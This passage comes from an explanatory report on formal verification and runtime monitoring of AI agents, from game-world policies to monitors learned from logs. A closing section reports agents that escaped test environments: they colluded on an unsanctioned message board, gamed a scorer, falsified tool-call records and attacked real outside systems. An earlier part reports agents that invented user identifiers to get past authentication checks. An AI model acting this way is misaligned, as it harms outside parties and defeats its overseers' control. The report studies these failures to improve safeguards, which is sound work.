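| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.97 | 17 | 38 | 13 s |
| Gemma 3n | 0.96 | 17 | 39 | 3 s |
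| Gemma 3 4B | 0.96 | 17 | 39 | 14 s |
| Mistral 7B | 0 | 4 | 10 | 0.5 s |
| Trained agent | 0.18 | 14 | 34 | Under 1 s |

The 17 states are the 16 squares and one state for a player that has fallen. Under the same rules, a player choosing every direction at random would fall with probability 0.986, so four of the language models did little better than chance.

The trained agent did about as well as possible. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026) gives 0.822 as the highest possible probability of reaching the goal, so a player whose runs always end at the goal or in a hole falls into a hole with probability at least 0.178.

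The game is harder than it looks because the obvious move is often a bad one. At square 4, DOWN leads towards the goal, but with probability 0.335 the player slips to the right, into a hole. LEFT can't make the player fall on that move, because it pushes the player against the edge of the grid, where it stays put or slips up or down.

### The player that never fell

Mistral's player visited only four squares, with ten transitions between them, and had zero chance of falling. These results are possible only if the model answered UP in every square of the top row. The player then stays where it is or slips left or right, so it remains in squares 0 to 3 forever and never reaches the goal.

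A safety property therefore needs to be paired with a progress property. The formula P≥0.8 [ ¬water U goal ] combines the two by requiring the player to reach the goal without first falling into the water, with probability at least 0.8. All five language models fail this test. Four of them reach the goal with probability at most 0.04, and Mistral never reaches it.

Mistral's answers are closer to good play than this result suggests. An optimal player can also answer UP in squares 1, 2 and 3. At square 0, it answers LEFT instead of UP, and about a third of the time it slips down to square 4, where the route to the goal begins. If a new version of Mistral changed this one answer, its player would reach squares that the original check did not cover, and the result of zero would no longer apply.

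The other two worlds have the same problem. In the taxi world, the prompt includes the taxi's position, its remaining fuel and the gas station's location, along with an instruction to avoid running out of fuel. The taxi was certain to run out under three of the models and never ran out under the other two. But the prompt doesn't mention passengers, so a taxi that never runs out may not be serving any. Each of the five chains has as many transitions as states, so every state has exactly one successor. Chance therefore played no part, and simulating a single run would have given the same answer.

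In the stock-market world, a trader tries to increase its capital to 50 without losing all its money and stocks. Llama's trader went bankrupt with probability 0.15, and its chain had 691 states and took 678 seconds to build and check. DeepSeek-R1 didn't finish within five hours. The other three models never went bankrupt, but that doesn't show they traded well, because a trader that never buys anything can't go bankrupt either. Gross and colleagues don't report how likely each trader was to reach 50.

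### What the verdict covers

The verdict applies only to one combination of language model, prompt and rule for reading the reply. A differently worded prompt may produce different answers, so it needs its own check. Gross and colleagues say they wanted to show that such checks are feasible, not to find the best prompts.

They also fixed the random seeds so that a model always gave the same answer to the same prompt. A language model's output is usually partly random. The method could handle this if the program had the probability of each action. For a model that answers LEFT 90% of the time and DOWN 10% of the time, the program would add the successors of both actions, weighted by those probabilities, and the result would still be a Markov chain. However, Ollama, the software that ran the models, didn't provide these probabilities.

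The agent also has no memory, because each prompt contains only the current state. An agent that sees its earlier moves may act differently when it returns to the same square, so the program would have to prompt it separately for every history. Each move on the ice has up to three outcomes, so there can be 3¹⁰ = 59,049 histories after ten moves, compared with 17 states. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) lists agents with memory and groups of agents as two open challenges.

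All three worlds were written by hand and contain a single agent. The language models were small open ones that ran on an ordinary computer, so their poor play is not evidence of how well today's strongest systems would play.

Waiting for the language models took most of the time. Llama's stock-market chain took about one second per state. At that rate, a million states would take 11.6 days, whereas PRISM-games checked the microgrid, which has over six million states, in about 20 minutes. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, took about 15 minutes per state in Frozen Lake, so a million states would take it 28 years. Running a hundred copies of a model at once could reduce the 11.6 days to about three hours.

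### Networks written by language models

The method in Gross's 2026 study avoids most of this waiting by having a language model write the weights of a small neural network, which then chooses the actions. This takes only a few calls to the language model in total, however many states the world has.

A language model can write such weights because simple networks can express exact rules. Let relu(z) be z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. For whole numbers, the expression

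relu(fuel − 3) − relu(fuel − 4)

is 1 if the taxi has at least 4 units of fuel and 0 if it has less. Two artificial neurons can compute it, and further neurons can combine several such conditions into a rule like "if fuel is low, drive to the gas station".

Gross used two newer language models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro, in 18 runs on versions of the same three worlds. In every run, the first network the model completed achieved the highest possible probability of success. Unlike the models in the earlier study, these models received the complete code of the world and could plan a whole strategy at once. The code is also public, so the models may have seen it in training.

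In another test, the taxi had to complete two jobs without its fuel ever falling below 4 units while it carried a passenger. One network met this requirement with probability 1, although it chose an optimal action in only 37.9% of the states. The language model then corrected the network using a list of optimal actions, which raised the share of states with an optimal action to 98.4% but lowered the probability of meeting the requirement to 0. That share includes many states the taxi never visits, while one bad choice in a state that every run passes through is enough to break the requirement. After the language model received the model checker's result, it repaired the network in one round.

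Gross also took six networks that completed two jobs with certainty and checked them on three jobs. Four of them always completed the third job, and the other two never did. The first check couldn't reveal this difference because it stopped at the end of the second job.

### Checking the text itself

A model checker can also analyse the text a language model produces, without any simulated world. Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assign a probability to each possible next token. Text generation can therefore be modelled as a Markov chain in which each state is the text so far. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) describes a program that follows only the most likely tokens at each step, up to a chosen total probability and a maximum number of tokens.

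The experiments covered the next two to ten tokens. The largest chain, with 260,351 states, modelled the next five tokens that Mistral 7B might write after "The player won because". The program took over six hours to build it and about seven more to check it. The text leaned towards male terms with probability 0.037 and towards female terms with probability 0.003.

These figures are minimums, because the program followed tokens with a total probability of only about 0.8 at each step. After five steps, about a third of the probability (0.8⁵) remains in the chain.

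Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, add the discarded probability to such minimums to get upper bounds, so each result is an interval. They checked a small language model that plans manufacturing steps. One version got every plan in its test set right when it always chose the most likely token. But on average, the checking program discarded continuations that held about 9% of the model's probability, and the model could produce these when choosing tokens at random. Even if the program finds no forbidden plan, there may be one among the discarded continuations.

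### Trained agents that take turns

*Turn-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model Checking* (Gross, 2025) extends the method to several trained agents. The state records whose turn it is, and the program gets the action from that agent's network, so the result is again a Markov chain.

| World | Agents | Event | Probability | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokémon battle, 5 hit points each | 2 | Agent 1 wins | 0.34 | 213 | 14 s |
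| Pokémon battle, 20 hit points each | 2 | Agent 1 uses its healing potion | 0.65 | 6,720 | 401 s |
| Collecting coins on a grid | 3 | Agents collide | 0.36 | 199 | 47 s |
| Choosing between two gambles | 25 | Agent 1 loses | 0 | 50 | 5 s |
| Choosing between two gambles | 100 | Agent 1 loses | 0 | 100 | 296 s |

Holding the networks fixed makes the models much smaller. With all choices left open, the battle with 20 hit points has 31.5 million states, and the model checker ran out of memory. The trained agents reach only 6,720 of these states. Even so, a full battle with 100 hit points was too large for the program to finish within 24 hours.

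The gambling world shows that the method can easily check a large group of agents if its members behave predictably. With all choices open, the model checker could handle at most 23 agents, whose model had about 100 million states. With fixed networks, Gross checked more than 100. The chain for 100 agents has only 100 states and 100 transitions, so each state has a single successor and chance plays no part. If each agent sometimes took the risky gamble and could be knocked out, there would be up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of surviving agents.

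When a network chooses its actions at random, the program also simplifies it by always taking the most likely action. It treats an agent that goes left 51% of the time and right 49% of the time as one that always goes left. The computed probability can therefore be much higher or lower than the real one.

### What fixed policies leave out

A Markov chain has no players, so checking one can't show that a result holds whatever the other agents do. The first Pokémon agent wins with probability 0.34 against one particular opponent. If someone retrains that opponent or replaces it with a stronger one, the figure no longer applies.

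In the game of agents A and B from the first section, suppose A's network always asks and B's always waits. If we fix both networks, the check returns 1 and doesn't cover what would happen if B blocked. If we let B choose freely, the result falls to 0.947.

To find out how a trained agent will fare against others, its owner can fix the agent's network and let the other agents choose any action. The program then has to run the network on every state the other agents could bring about, which may be far more states than they reach in ordinary play. A language model that takes one second per answer would need about 28 hours for 100,000 states.

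### Games in which networks perceive the world

Neuro-symbolic games combine neural networks, used only for perception, with players whose strategies are not fixed. This suits a car that recognises its surroundings with a neural network but chooses its route with ordinary software.

Verification is difficult because positions and speeds vary continuously, so there are infinitely many states. Yan, Santos and colleagues (2022), in *Strategy Synthesis for Zero-Sum Neuro-Symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games*, divide the state space into regions where the network's output is constant. Value iteration can then store one number for each region. In their example, two vehicles look for parking spaces in a square area, and a network assigns every position to one of 16 cells.

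The program usually needs more regions than the network has outputs. Suppose a network divides a line into cells of length 1, and a vehicle moves 0.3 to the right in each step. Vehicles at 0.5 and 0.8 start in the same cell but are in different cells after one step. To predict the network's next output, the program has to cut the first cell at 0.7. Predicting two steps ahead requires another cut at 0.4, and three steps ahead another at 0.1.

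The method works for discounted rewards, which count for less the later they arrive. With a discount factor of 0.9, each round of value iteration reduces the largest error by at least 10%, so the program can calculate when it is close enough to the true value. Yan and colleagues also assume that the players see the whole state, so a vehicle's strategy can use exact positions even though its network outputs only a cell.

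In *Finite-horizon Equilibria for Neuro-symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games*, Yan, Santos and colleagues (2022) look for equilibria in such games. In their main example, two aircraft approach each other. Each aircraft has nine neural networks that together give the pilot one of nine advisories every second, such as "do not climb". The networks' inputs are the difference in altitude, the two climb rates and the time until the aircraft are too close horizontally. Each pilot then picks one of three accelerations, and the model records how much the pilot trusts the advice.

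Kwiatkowska and colleagues report in their overview of this work that the equilibrium strategies brought the aircraft to a safe difference in altitude sooner than zero-sum strategies did. As with the robots on the grid, the better result depends on both pilots following the equilibrium.

The published strategies start only three or four seconds before the aircraft get too close. With three seconds left, both pilots should always follow the advice, but with four, one of them should ignore it once.

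The model quickly becomes too large as the period gets longer. The pilots have 3 × 3 = 9 joint choices per second, and each pilot's trust either changes or stays the same, so a state can have up to 9 × 4 = 36 successors. This allows up to 46,656 possible courses of events over three seconds and almost 4 × 10¹⁵ over ten.

Working backwards from the last step is faster but can produce an arbitrarily bad equilibrium. Players sometimes cooperate early only because they would otherwise face a worse equilibrium later, and a program that always picks the best equilibrium for the later steps removes this threat. Yan and colleagues therefore start with an equilibrium and improve it piece by piece.

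A general method can't drop the time limit, because no program can decide for every neuro-symbolic game whether the agents can eventually reach a goal, even if the games involve no chance. In 2022, the software for these games was still a set of prototypes that used parts of PRISM-games.

Dividing the inputs into regions is practical for the aircraft because their networks receive only four numbers. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible texts of 1,000 tokens, and similar texts don't necessarily lead to similar behaviour. When Gross and colleagues replaced "player" with "athlete" or "contestant" in a short opening phrase, the probability of male terms in the continuation changed considerably. Putting all three phrases in one region would hide this difference.

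## Tool-using agents modelled from their logs

No one has written an MDP of the environment in which an agent repairs software or carries out tasks on the web, so a program can't query the agent's network in every state, as it could on the frozen lake. But such agents leave logs, or traces, that record their situations, the tools they called and what happened next. Researchers can count how often one kind of situation followed another, turn the counts into probabilities and pass the resulting model to a model checker, much as others did with customers' records.

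Few studies have modelled tool-using agents from their logs. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing the safety of language-model agents. Thirteen used temporal logic, a family of formal languages for stating that something is always true or eventually happens. Only one, ProbGuard, used a probabilistic model. A repeat of the search in September 2026 found 11 relevant studies that the review had missed, including AgentGuard, which also learns a probabilistic model.

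### From a log to a Markov chain

ProbGuard (Wang and Wei, 2025) monitors an agent and intervenes when the agent seems likely to enter an unsafe situation. The paper gives the example of a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on.

An expert first chooses the facts that define a state. Here they are whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away too long. Three yes-or-no facts allow at most eight states, and the program drops impossible combinations. The expert also marks the unsafe states. The model omits everything else about the robot, including the text in its context.

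The program then counts transitions. In the published example, the robot was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times, and in 31 of these cases the stove was on in the next step. The estimated probability of this transition is 31/184, or 16.85%.

With few traces, some possible transitions never appear, and plain counting gives them a probability of zero. ProbGuard therefore adds 1 to the count of every transition that the expert's rules allow. If three transitions are possible from the state above, the estimate changes to 32/187, or 17.1%, and a transition that never occurred gets 1/187, or 0.5%. This correction has a large effect on small samples. After 30 visits to a state with three possible transitions, an unseen transition into danger gets a probability of 1/33, or 3%, however rare it really is.

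Finally, for each state of the chain, PRISM calculates the probability of never reaching an unsafe state. If this probability falls below a chosen threshold while the agent is working, ProbGuard either stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt. In one example, the probability is 0.86 and the threshold is 0.9. The warning includes the safety rule, the current state and the risky transition, and it is up to the agent to revise its plan.

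### How many traces the error bound requires

Wang and Wei calculate how many traces are needed to keep the error within 0.1 with 95% confidence. Estimating the probability of reaching an unsafe state takes between 185 and 1,016 traces for the driving chains. Okamoto's inequality also requires 185 runs to estimate a single probability by plain counting. A stronger guarantee covering many properties at once takes between 530 and about 100,000 traces for the household tasks.

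The requirement varies so much because small errors in the transition probabilities can have very different effects on the answer. For the broken machine in the microgrid section, overestimating the daily chance of repair by 0.001 would raise the answer from 0.5 to 0.67. A car's state changes just as rarely, staying the same in more than 99.9% of control cycles. The stronger guarantee would need an impractical number of driving traces, so for the car Wang and Wei settle for plain counts, which treat unseen transitions as impossible.

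The experiments used only 30 traces per driving scenario or household task, to test whether the warnings would be useful with realistic amounts of data. By Okamoto's inequality, 30 traces determine a single probability only to within 0.25. Even if all 30 were safe, the true rate of unsafe runs could be as high as 9.5% at 95% confidence.

The main limit here is the shortage of data. Model size, which limited most of the earlier cases, hardly matters. Wang and Wei measured running times for household models with up to 32 states, while PRISM can handle millions of states.

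### How well the warnings worked

The driving tests used Apollo, a self-driving program that combines neural networks with handwritten rules and contains no language model. In each of seven scenarios, the car eventually broke a traffic law or crashed, and ProbGuard gave a warning beforehand. The table shows how the threshold affected the warnings.

| Required probability of staying safe | Shortest average warning | Longest average warning | False alarms on safe runs |
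|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.01 s | 15.84 s | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.01 s | 23.02 s | 75% |
| 0.7 | 0.77 s | 38.66 s | 100% |

The warning time of 38.66 seconds means little because every safe run also set off the alarm at that threshold. At the threshold with no false alarms, three of the seven scenarios had less than a second of warning. The shortest warning, 0.01 seconds, is too short to use because a single check takes about 0.1 seconds.

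The household tests used GPT-4o mini, a small language model from 2024, as the agent in a simulated home. The last column below assumes that no run counted as both unsafe and completed.

| Intervention | Threshold | Unsafe | Task completed | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 41% | 59% | 0% |
| Stop the agent | 0.3 | 29% | 49% | 22% |
| Stop the agent | 0.5 | 21% | 41% | 38% |
| Stop the agent | 0.7 | 5% | 20% | 74% |
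| Stop the agent | 0.9 | 3% | 10% | 87% |
| Add a warning to the prompt | 0.9 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

The strictest setting cut unsafe runs by 94%, but mostly by preventing the agent from finishing. Only 13% of runs finished, and one in five of those was unsafe, compared with two in five without a monitor. ProbGuard therefore cut the unsafe share of finished runs by about half, which is better than stopping runs at random but a much smaller improvement than 94%. Warnings were a better compromise, because they left as many runs unfinished as stopping the agent at a threshold of 0.5, but fewer runs were unsafe and more were successful.

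The monitor takes about 430 milliseconds to call PRISM for each household decision, but storing the answers for all states in advance reduces the delay to less than 50 milliseconds. The rules that turn raw observations into states took 200 to 250 lines of code per field. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence for the driving warnings as very low, partly because it comes from a single study in narrow domains.

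### When tool calls become choices

*AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) learns an MDP in which each tool is an action the agent can choose. Developers list the states and actions in a configuration file and add a function call to the agent's code that records every transition. A background process updates the transition counts as the agent works and regularly sends the latest model to Storm.

The AgentGuard paper uses the example of RepairAgent, a language-model agent that fixes software bugs with 14 tools. Its states include understanding the bug, collecting information and trying a fix. Storm can calculate the highest probability of a successful fix and the lowest expected number of steps. If the step count is high, the agent may be stuck in a loop. The paper presents AgentGuard as a proof of concept and gives no trace counts, accuracy, false-alarm rate or measured cost.

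The highest probability is also a poor forecast of what the agent will do. In Koohestani's illustration, after forming a hypothesis the agent searches the code 75% of the time and looks for similar function calls 25% of the time. Suppose these choices lead to a fix with probabilities 0.4 and 0.8, respectively. The agent then succeeds with probability 0.75 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.5, as a Markov chain would show. Storm's maximum for the MDP is 0.8, because it is calculated as if the agent always made the better choice.

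*TriCEGAR* (Koohestani, Görpelioğlu et al., 2026) replaces the handwritten states with states learned from logs. Its program sorts logged situations with yes-or-no questions, such as whether the agent has written any files, and picks the questions whose answers best predict the next tool call. The researchers tested it on a simple file-handling agent, using 1,000 ordinary traces generated from random reads and writes, plus 1,000 traces with deliberate anomalies. The program detected traces with an unusual length or an unusual balance of reads and writes, but it raised many false alarms about the balance. The researchers suspect that some states were too broad, and they had not yet built the step that would split them.

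This program calculates the best case, which is the highest probability of success and the lowest probability of failure. An owner who wants a cautious figure needs the lowest probability of success or the highest probability of failure, which Storm can calculate from the same model.

### One state with two histories

A state that is too broad can hide a serious risk. Suppose agents reached the state "has credentials" 100 times. In 50 cases they took route A, such as asking the user for a password, and none failed afterwards. In the other 50 they took route B, such as finding a password in an old file, and 10 failed. A Markov chain with a single state for both routes gives a failure probability of 10%, even though agents that took route B failed 20% of the time.

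A monitor that intervenes when the risk exceeds 15% would never stop an agent in this state, even on route B, while one with a 5% limit would stop every agent in it. Collecting more logs only makes the 10% estimate more precise. Wang and Wei acknowledge that their error bound covers error from having too few traces but not from a poor choice of states.

The 10% failure rate is the correct average only while half the agents use each route. If 80% of them start using route B, the average rises to 16%. The pooled chain can also get an average wrong when the split stays even. Suppose each agent has to pass through the state ten times and always uses the same route. The chain gives a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, that an agent never fails. The correct figure is 55%, because all the agents on route A succeed and 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, of those on route B do.

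The remedy is to split the state by route. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) describes a program that builds Markov chains from agents' traces and tests whether the previous state should be part of the model. The test weighs how much better the longer history explains the data against the number of extra probabilities it requires:

score = −2 × (gain in log-likelihood) + 2 × (extra probabilities)

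A negative score favours the longer history. In the example, splitting the state raises the log-likelihood from −32.5 to −25.0 and requires one extra probability, so the score for this state is about −13 and the test would detect the problem. With a tenth of the data (five visits by each route and one failure in total), the score is +0.5, so the test would keep the pooled state even though the observed failure rates are the same as in the full data.

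The test can also miss differences that arose earlier. If both routes end by opening the same payment page, the previous state is the same for all agents. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) provides evidence that, in conversations with language models, earlier turns also affect whether a behaviour appears again, though the latest turn has by far the strongest influence.

Adding history to the states quickly increases the amount of data needed. A chain with 32 states has up to 1,024 pairs of successive states and 32,768 sequences of three. Thirty traces of 20 steps each contain only 600 transitions, fewer than one for each pair. Recording one extra fact, such as whether the agent used route B, only doubles the number of states to 64, but someone has to suspect that the route matters. The states learned by Koohestani and colleagues' program might not reveal it, because the program separates states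 by differences in the next tool call. If agents on both routes call the same tool next, the program has no basis for separating them, even if one group fails more often.

A model can track some kinds of history without extra data. To check that a car moves off within ten seconds of a green light, ProbGuard adds a countdown with 103 possible values. This multiplies the states but adds no probabilities to estimate, because the countdown changes by a fixed rule. But it doesn't solve the problem of the two routes, because the model still uses the same estimates for the car whatever the countdown's value.

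### What the logs leave out

Logs record only what agents have done. If no agent has ever deleted a customer database, a model based on plain counts gives deletion a probability of zero, even when Storm searches for the worst possible sequence of tool calls. Koohestani and colleagues use such counts to recognise behaviour that differs from the past. A safety guarantee based on the same counts would leave out every danger that has not yet occurred. It would also leave out the best attack of an opponent that saves it for later, as in the learning problem studied by Asadi and colleagues.

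Logs can be misleading even about tools that agents use often. Suppose half of a repair agent's patches are for easy bugs and half for hard ones, but the model's state doesn't record which. The agent submits the easy patches at once, and 90% of them work. It does more research on the hard ones, and 50% of those work, so its overall success rate is 70%.

An MDP learned from these logs contains two actions, "submit" with a success probability of 0.9 and "research" with 0.5, so the model checker returns "always submit" as the best strategy. But if only 20% of the hard patches would work without more research, always submitting succeeds 55% of the time, which is worse than what the agent was already doing. A tester could detect this from data only by making the agent submit some hard patches without more research, or by recording how hard each bug is.

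*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for enforcing written security policies while an agent runs, using detectors that sometimes make mistakes. The method requires the detectors' error rates but no forecast of the agent's next step. It calculates upper bounds on the chance of a violation that hold however the detectors' errors are related. Suppose private data can leak only if two detectors both miss it, and each misses 5% of cases. The chance of a leak is 0.25% if their errors are independent and 5% if they miss the same cases, so the method would give a bound of 5%.

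### Estimates that go out of date

A company that updates its agent's network may change any of the probabilities in the model. Suppose the old version failed in 200 of 1,000 visits to a state, and the new version has failed in 40 of 100. Combining the counts gives a failure rate of 22%, well below the 40% observed for the new version. The program in *Measuring the Unmeasurable* includes a second test, which checks for such changes, and the paper recommends splitting the data if the test finds one. That leaves 100 visits for estimating the new version's failure rate, enough to determine it only to within 14 percentage points by Okamoto's inequality.

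If only part of a system changes, its owner may be able to keep the rest of the model. In *Verification and External Parameter Inference for Stochastic World Models*, Calinescu, Getir Yaman and colleagues (2025) leave some probabilities as parameters and set them from logs, tests or expert knowledge. In their model of a robot that helps people dress, the chance of picking up a coat depends on the lighting and the position of the peg, so it has to come from tests of the robot arm. After moving the peg, an engineer could measure this chance again and keep the other estimates. Updating an agent's language model could change any of its estimated probabilities, because the same network chooses every action.

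ProbGuard collects all its traces before the agent goes into use and doesn't update them. But its warnings change the agent's context, so the agent may behave differently than it did in the traces. In a study of customer-service tasks described by Dantas and colleagues, a monitor blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. When the monitor blocked one route, the agents invented user identifiers to get past the authentication checks. A chain learned from unmonitored runs would probably underestimate the probability of such behaviour.

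A change in an opponent's behaviour can be worse than a change of network, because an attacker chooses it. Suppose attackers try a certain trick in 5% of an agent's runs and it works 60% of the time, so that it succeeds in 3% of the logged runs. Once attackers discover how well it works, they can use it in every run, and the chance of success per run rises to 60%. The Markov chain excludes this possibility because it fixes the attackers' behaviour at the frequencies in the logs, whereas a stochastic game would let them choose when to use the trick.

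### Learning a game between agents

Koohestani proposes stochastic games and PRISM-games as a next step for AgentGuard, so that it can analyse several agents together. Wang and Wei tested ProbGuard on one agent at a time. Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies. Two of these verified systems with several agents, and neither used a game.

Learning a game requires more data than learning a chain. If two agents have four tools each, every state has 16 joint actions, so 32 states have 512 combinations of state and joint action. The 600 transitions in the earlier example would provide only about one observation of each combination, even if the agents tried them all equally often.

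*Robust PAC Learning of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) presents the closest method so far. It learns the probabilities of a game in which two players with separate goals choose at the same time. With a chosen level of confidence, it returns either an approximate equilibrium or a finding that no exact equilibrium in memoryless strategies exists. He and Parker tested it on six benchmark games, none involving language-model agents.

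The user has to supply the states, actions, rewards and possible transitions, so only the probabilities are unknown. The program also controls both players while it learns, so it can steer them towards combinations it has rarely tried. Even so, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the published formula for the worst-case limit on the number of runs gives about 160 billion for 32 states, 16 joint actions, runs of ten steps, rewards of at most 1, an error of 0.1 and at least a 10% chance of reaching any relevant combination.

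A company could use this method in a test environment where it runs its agent and a simulated attacker, but not on logs of real attacks, because real attackers decide which moves to try.

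## The agents that left their test environments in 2026

Logs don't contain moves that no agent has made yet, and a list of actions written by hand may omit them too. In 2026, agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of the environments where the companies were testing the agents' hacking skills and reached real systems. Both companies had assumed the agents were isolated, so the incidents show which facts a modeller could have missed.

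### Isolated agents with a shared message board

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. Each agent had to break into a target program and retrieve a piece of data as proof. OpenAI meant the agents to have no contact with one another. But METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of them communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

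The agents used a shared package repository, a store from which they installed software, as a message board. The repository didn't keep their activity separate. Within a few hours of the first message, more than 50 agents had found the board and posted over a thousand messages. By July 13, they had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

The benchmark's developers had unintentionally given many of these agents tasks that were impossible to solve as set. The agents looked for ways to make the automated scorer pass them anyway. They soon had answers the scorer would have accepted, but they wrongly believed it would also check how they had obtained those answers. METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

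METR's team spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. The team warns that these agents were often unreliable and that a small part of the activity is missing from the data, so its counts are approximate.

### Simulations connected to the internet

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents, three of which it had disclosed in July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The incidents occurred in seven runs by four Claude language models, in evaluations built by the same outside partner. The prompts described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. None of the prompts stated which systems were part of the exercise. Each run had one agent, and Anthropic found no coordination between agents and no attempt to hide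 what they did.

The agents interpreted their situations differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that it was part of the exercise. An unreleased language model concluded that it was working on a replica of the entire internet and stopped when it realised its mistake. Claude Mythos 5 kept stating that its surroundings were simulated, despite considerable evidence that they were real.

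Anthropic tested whether this stated belief explained the behaviour by restarting Mythos 5 from points in its transcript and editing the evidence. Clearer signs of a real environment made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it generally carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic had first described the incidents as closer to operational failures. It now also blames the language models' biased reasoning and recklessness, and says it shouldn't have relied so much on what Claude said it believed.

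### What a game model would have needed

The table lists the facts that a modeller would have had to know before the tests.

| Part of the model | OpenAI incident | Anthropic incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Channel | The shared package repository | The open internet connection |
| Available actions | Exchange messages, assign work, falsify records, attack outside systems | Attack outside systems |
| Possible misconfiguration | Isolation that didn't cover the repository; impossible tasks | Internet access left on; no stated limits on targets |
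| Agents' beliefs | The scorer checks how an agent got its answer | The internet is simulated, or the real target is part of the exercise |
| Agents' aims | Pass the scorer and help other agents pass | Complete the exercise |

A worst-case analysis doesn't need the last two rows. To check whether the agents can reach an outside system, the model checker assumes they take the most harmful actions available, whatever they believe or want. Treating all the agents as one player that sees everything would also have covered what they shared on the unlisted message board, but not new actions they developed together, such as falsifying the record of their own tool calls.

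Beliefs and aims matter for predicting what agents will do. A modeller who based the game on the true scoring rule would have predicted that an agent with an acceptable answer would submit it and stop. In that game, the agent would have had no reason to attack Hugging Face. Likewise, a modeller who expected Mythos 5 to weigh the evidence correctly would have predicted that it would stop much earlier than it did.

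Assuming that each OpenAI agent cared only about its own score would also have been wrong. Some risked failing their own task by running experiments to gather information for the others. Recruiting agents looked for volunteers that had little of their budget left. PRISM-games similarly lets a player with nothing left to gain help the other, but these agents were helping each other cheat.

The agents also took on different roles. METR estimates that one coordinator sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to it. A model that only counted identical agents would not have captured the coordinator's influence.

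### What a tool could have calculated

Once a modeller has listed an open connection and the action "contact an outside system", it is clear without a model checker that an agent can leave its test environment. The model checker is useful here for comparing safeguards.

Suppose 1% of test environments have an open connection by mistake, and a separate check before launch catches 90% of these mistakes. A run then has a 0.1% chance of starting with an open connection. If there is no other way out, the agent's chance of reaching an outside system is at most 0.1%, however it behaves.

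Better behaviour would reduce the risk further, but a guarantee can't easily rely on it. In Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, and two newer language models did so about 30% of the time. If the 30% rate applied to real environments, the risk would fall from 0.1% to 0.03%. Anthropic is cautious about applying these results to the real world, partly because the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated.

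A model checker could also have calculated how much monitoring the message board needed. If OpenAI had known about the board and inspected a random 1% of messages, the chance of inspecting none of the first thousand would have been 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. If it had inspected only 0.1%, the chance would have been 37%. A stochastic game could also include the agents' responses to inspections, such as sending fewer messages.

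A model checker tries every possible combination of the actions listed in its model but never adds new ones, so it could not have discovered that the repository could carry messages or that the internet connection was on. A model learned from earlier logs would have had the same gap if those logs contained no such messages. The logs from the incident aren't fully reliable, because about 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained falsified tool calls, although the falsified calls METR noticed were small tests.

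### One missing action

The first section showed that, in the game between agents A and B, A's guaranteed chance of success falls from 0.947 to 0.9 if B has one unlisted action that always makes the task fail. A certificate for 0.94 would then be false. Repeating the calculation with a more accurate algorithm wouldn't reveal the problem, because the calculation contains no error.

An owner who doubts the list can ask a more cautious question:

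⟨⟨A⟩⟩ Pmax=? [ ¬s1 U done ]

The answer to the cautious question is the highest probability with which A can finish before B gets to act in state s1. That probability is 0.9, whatever actions B has there, listed or not, but it assumes that B can't interfere anywhere else. For agents with an unexpected internet connection, the answer may be close to 0, because they can use the connection from the start.

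### Monitoring the assumptions

A monitor can compare a running system with its model and raise an alarm when they disagree. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes such monitors as gamblers who bet against the model. The monitor starts with a wealth of 1 and may only place bets that have no expected profit if the model is right. If it raises the alarm when its wealth reaches 20, the probability of a false alarm is at most 1/20, however long it runs.

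In B's state, the model allows the task to fail with probability at most 0.5. The monitor could multiply its wealth by 1.5 after each failure and by 0.5 each time play returns to A. If the true failure probability is p, wealth is multiplied on average by 1.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5 + p, which is at most 1 under the model. If B always uses its unlisted action, the wealth passes 20 at the eighth failure. This takes about 80 tasks on average, since play reaches B in one task out of ten.

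An outcome with zero probability in the model triggers the alarm at once. Kurečka and colleagues tested their monitors in 925 cases across 23 environments, and their new design generally detected errors sooner than existing designs.

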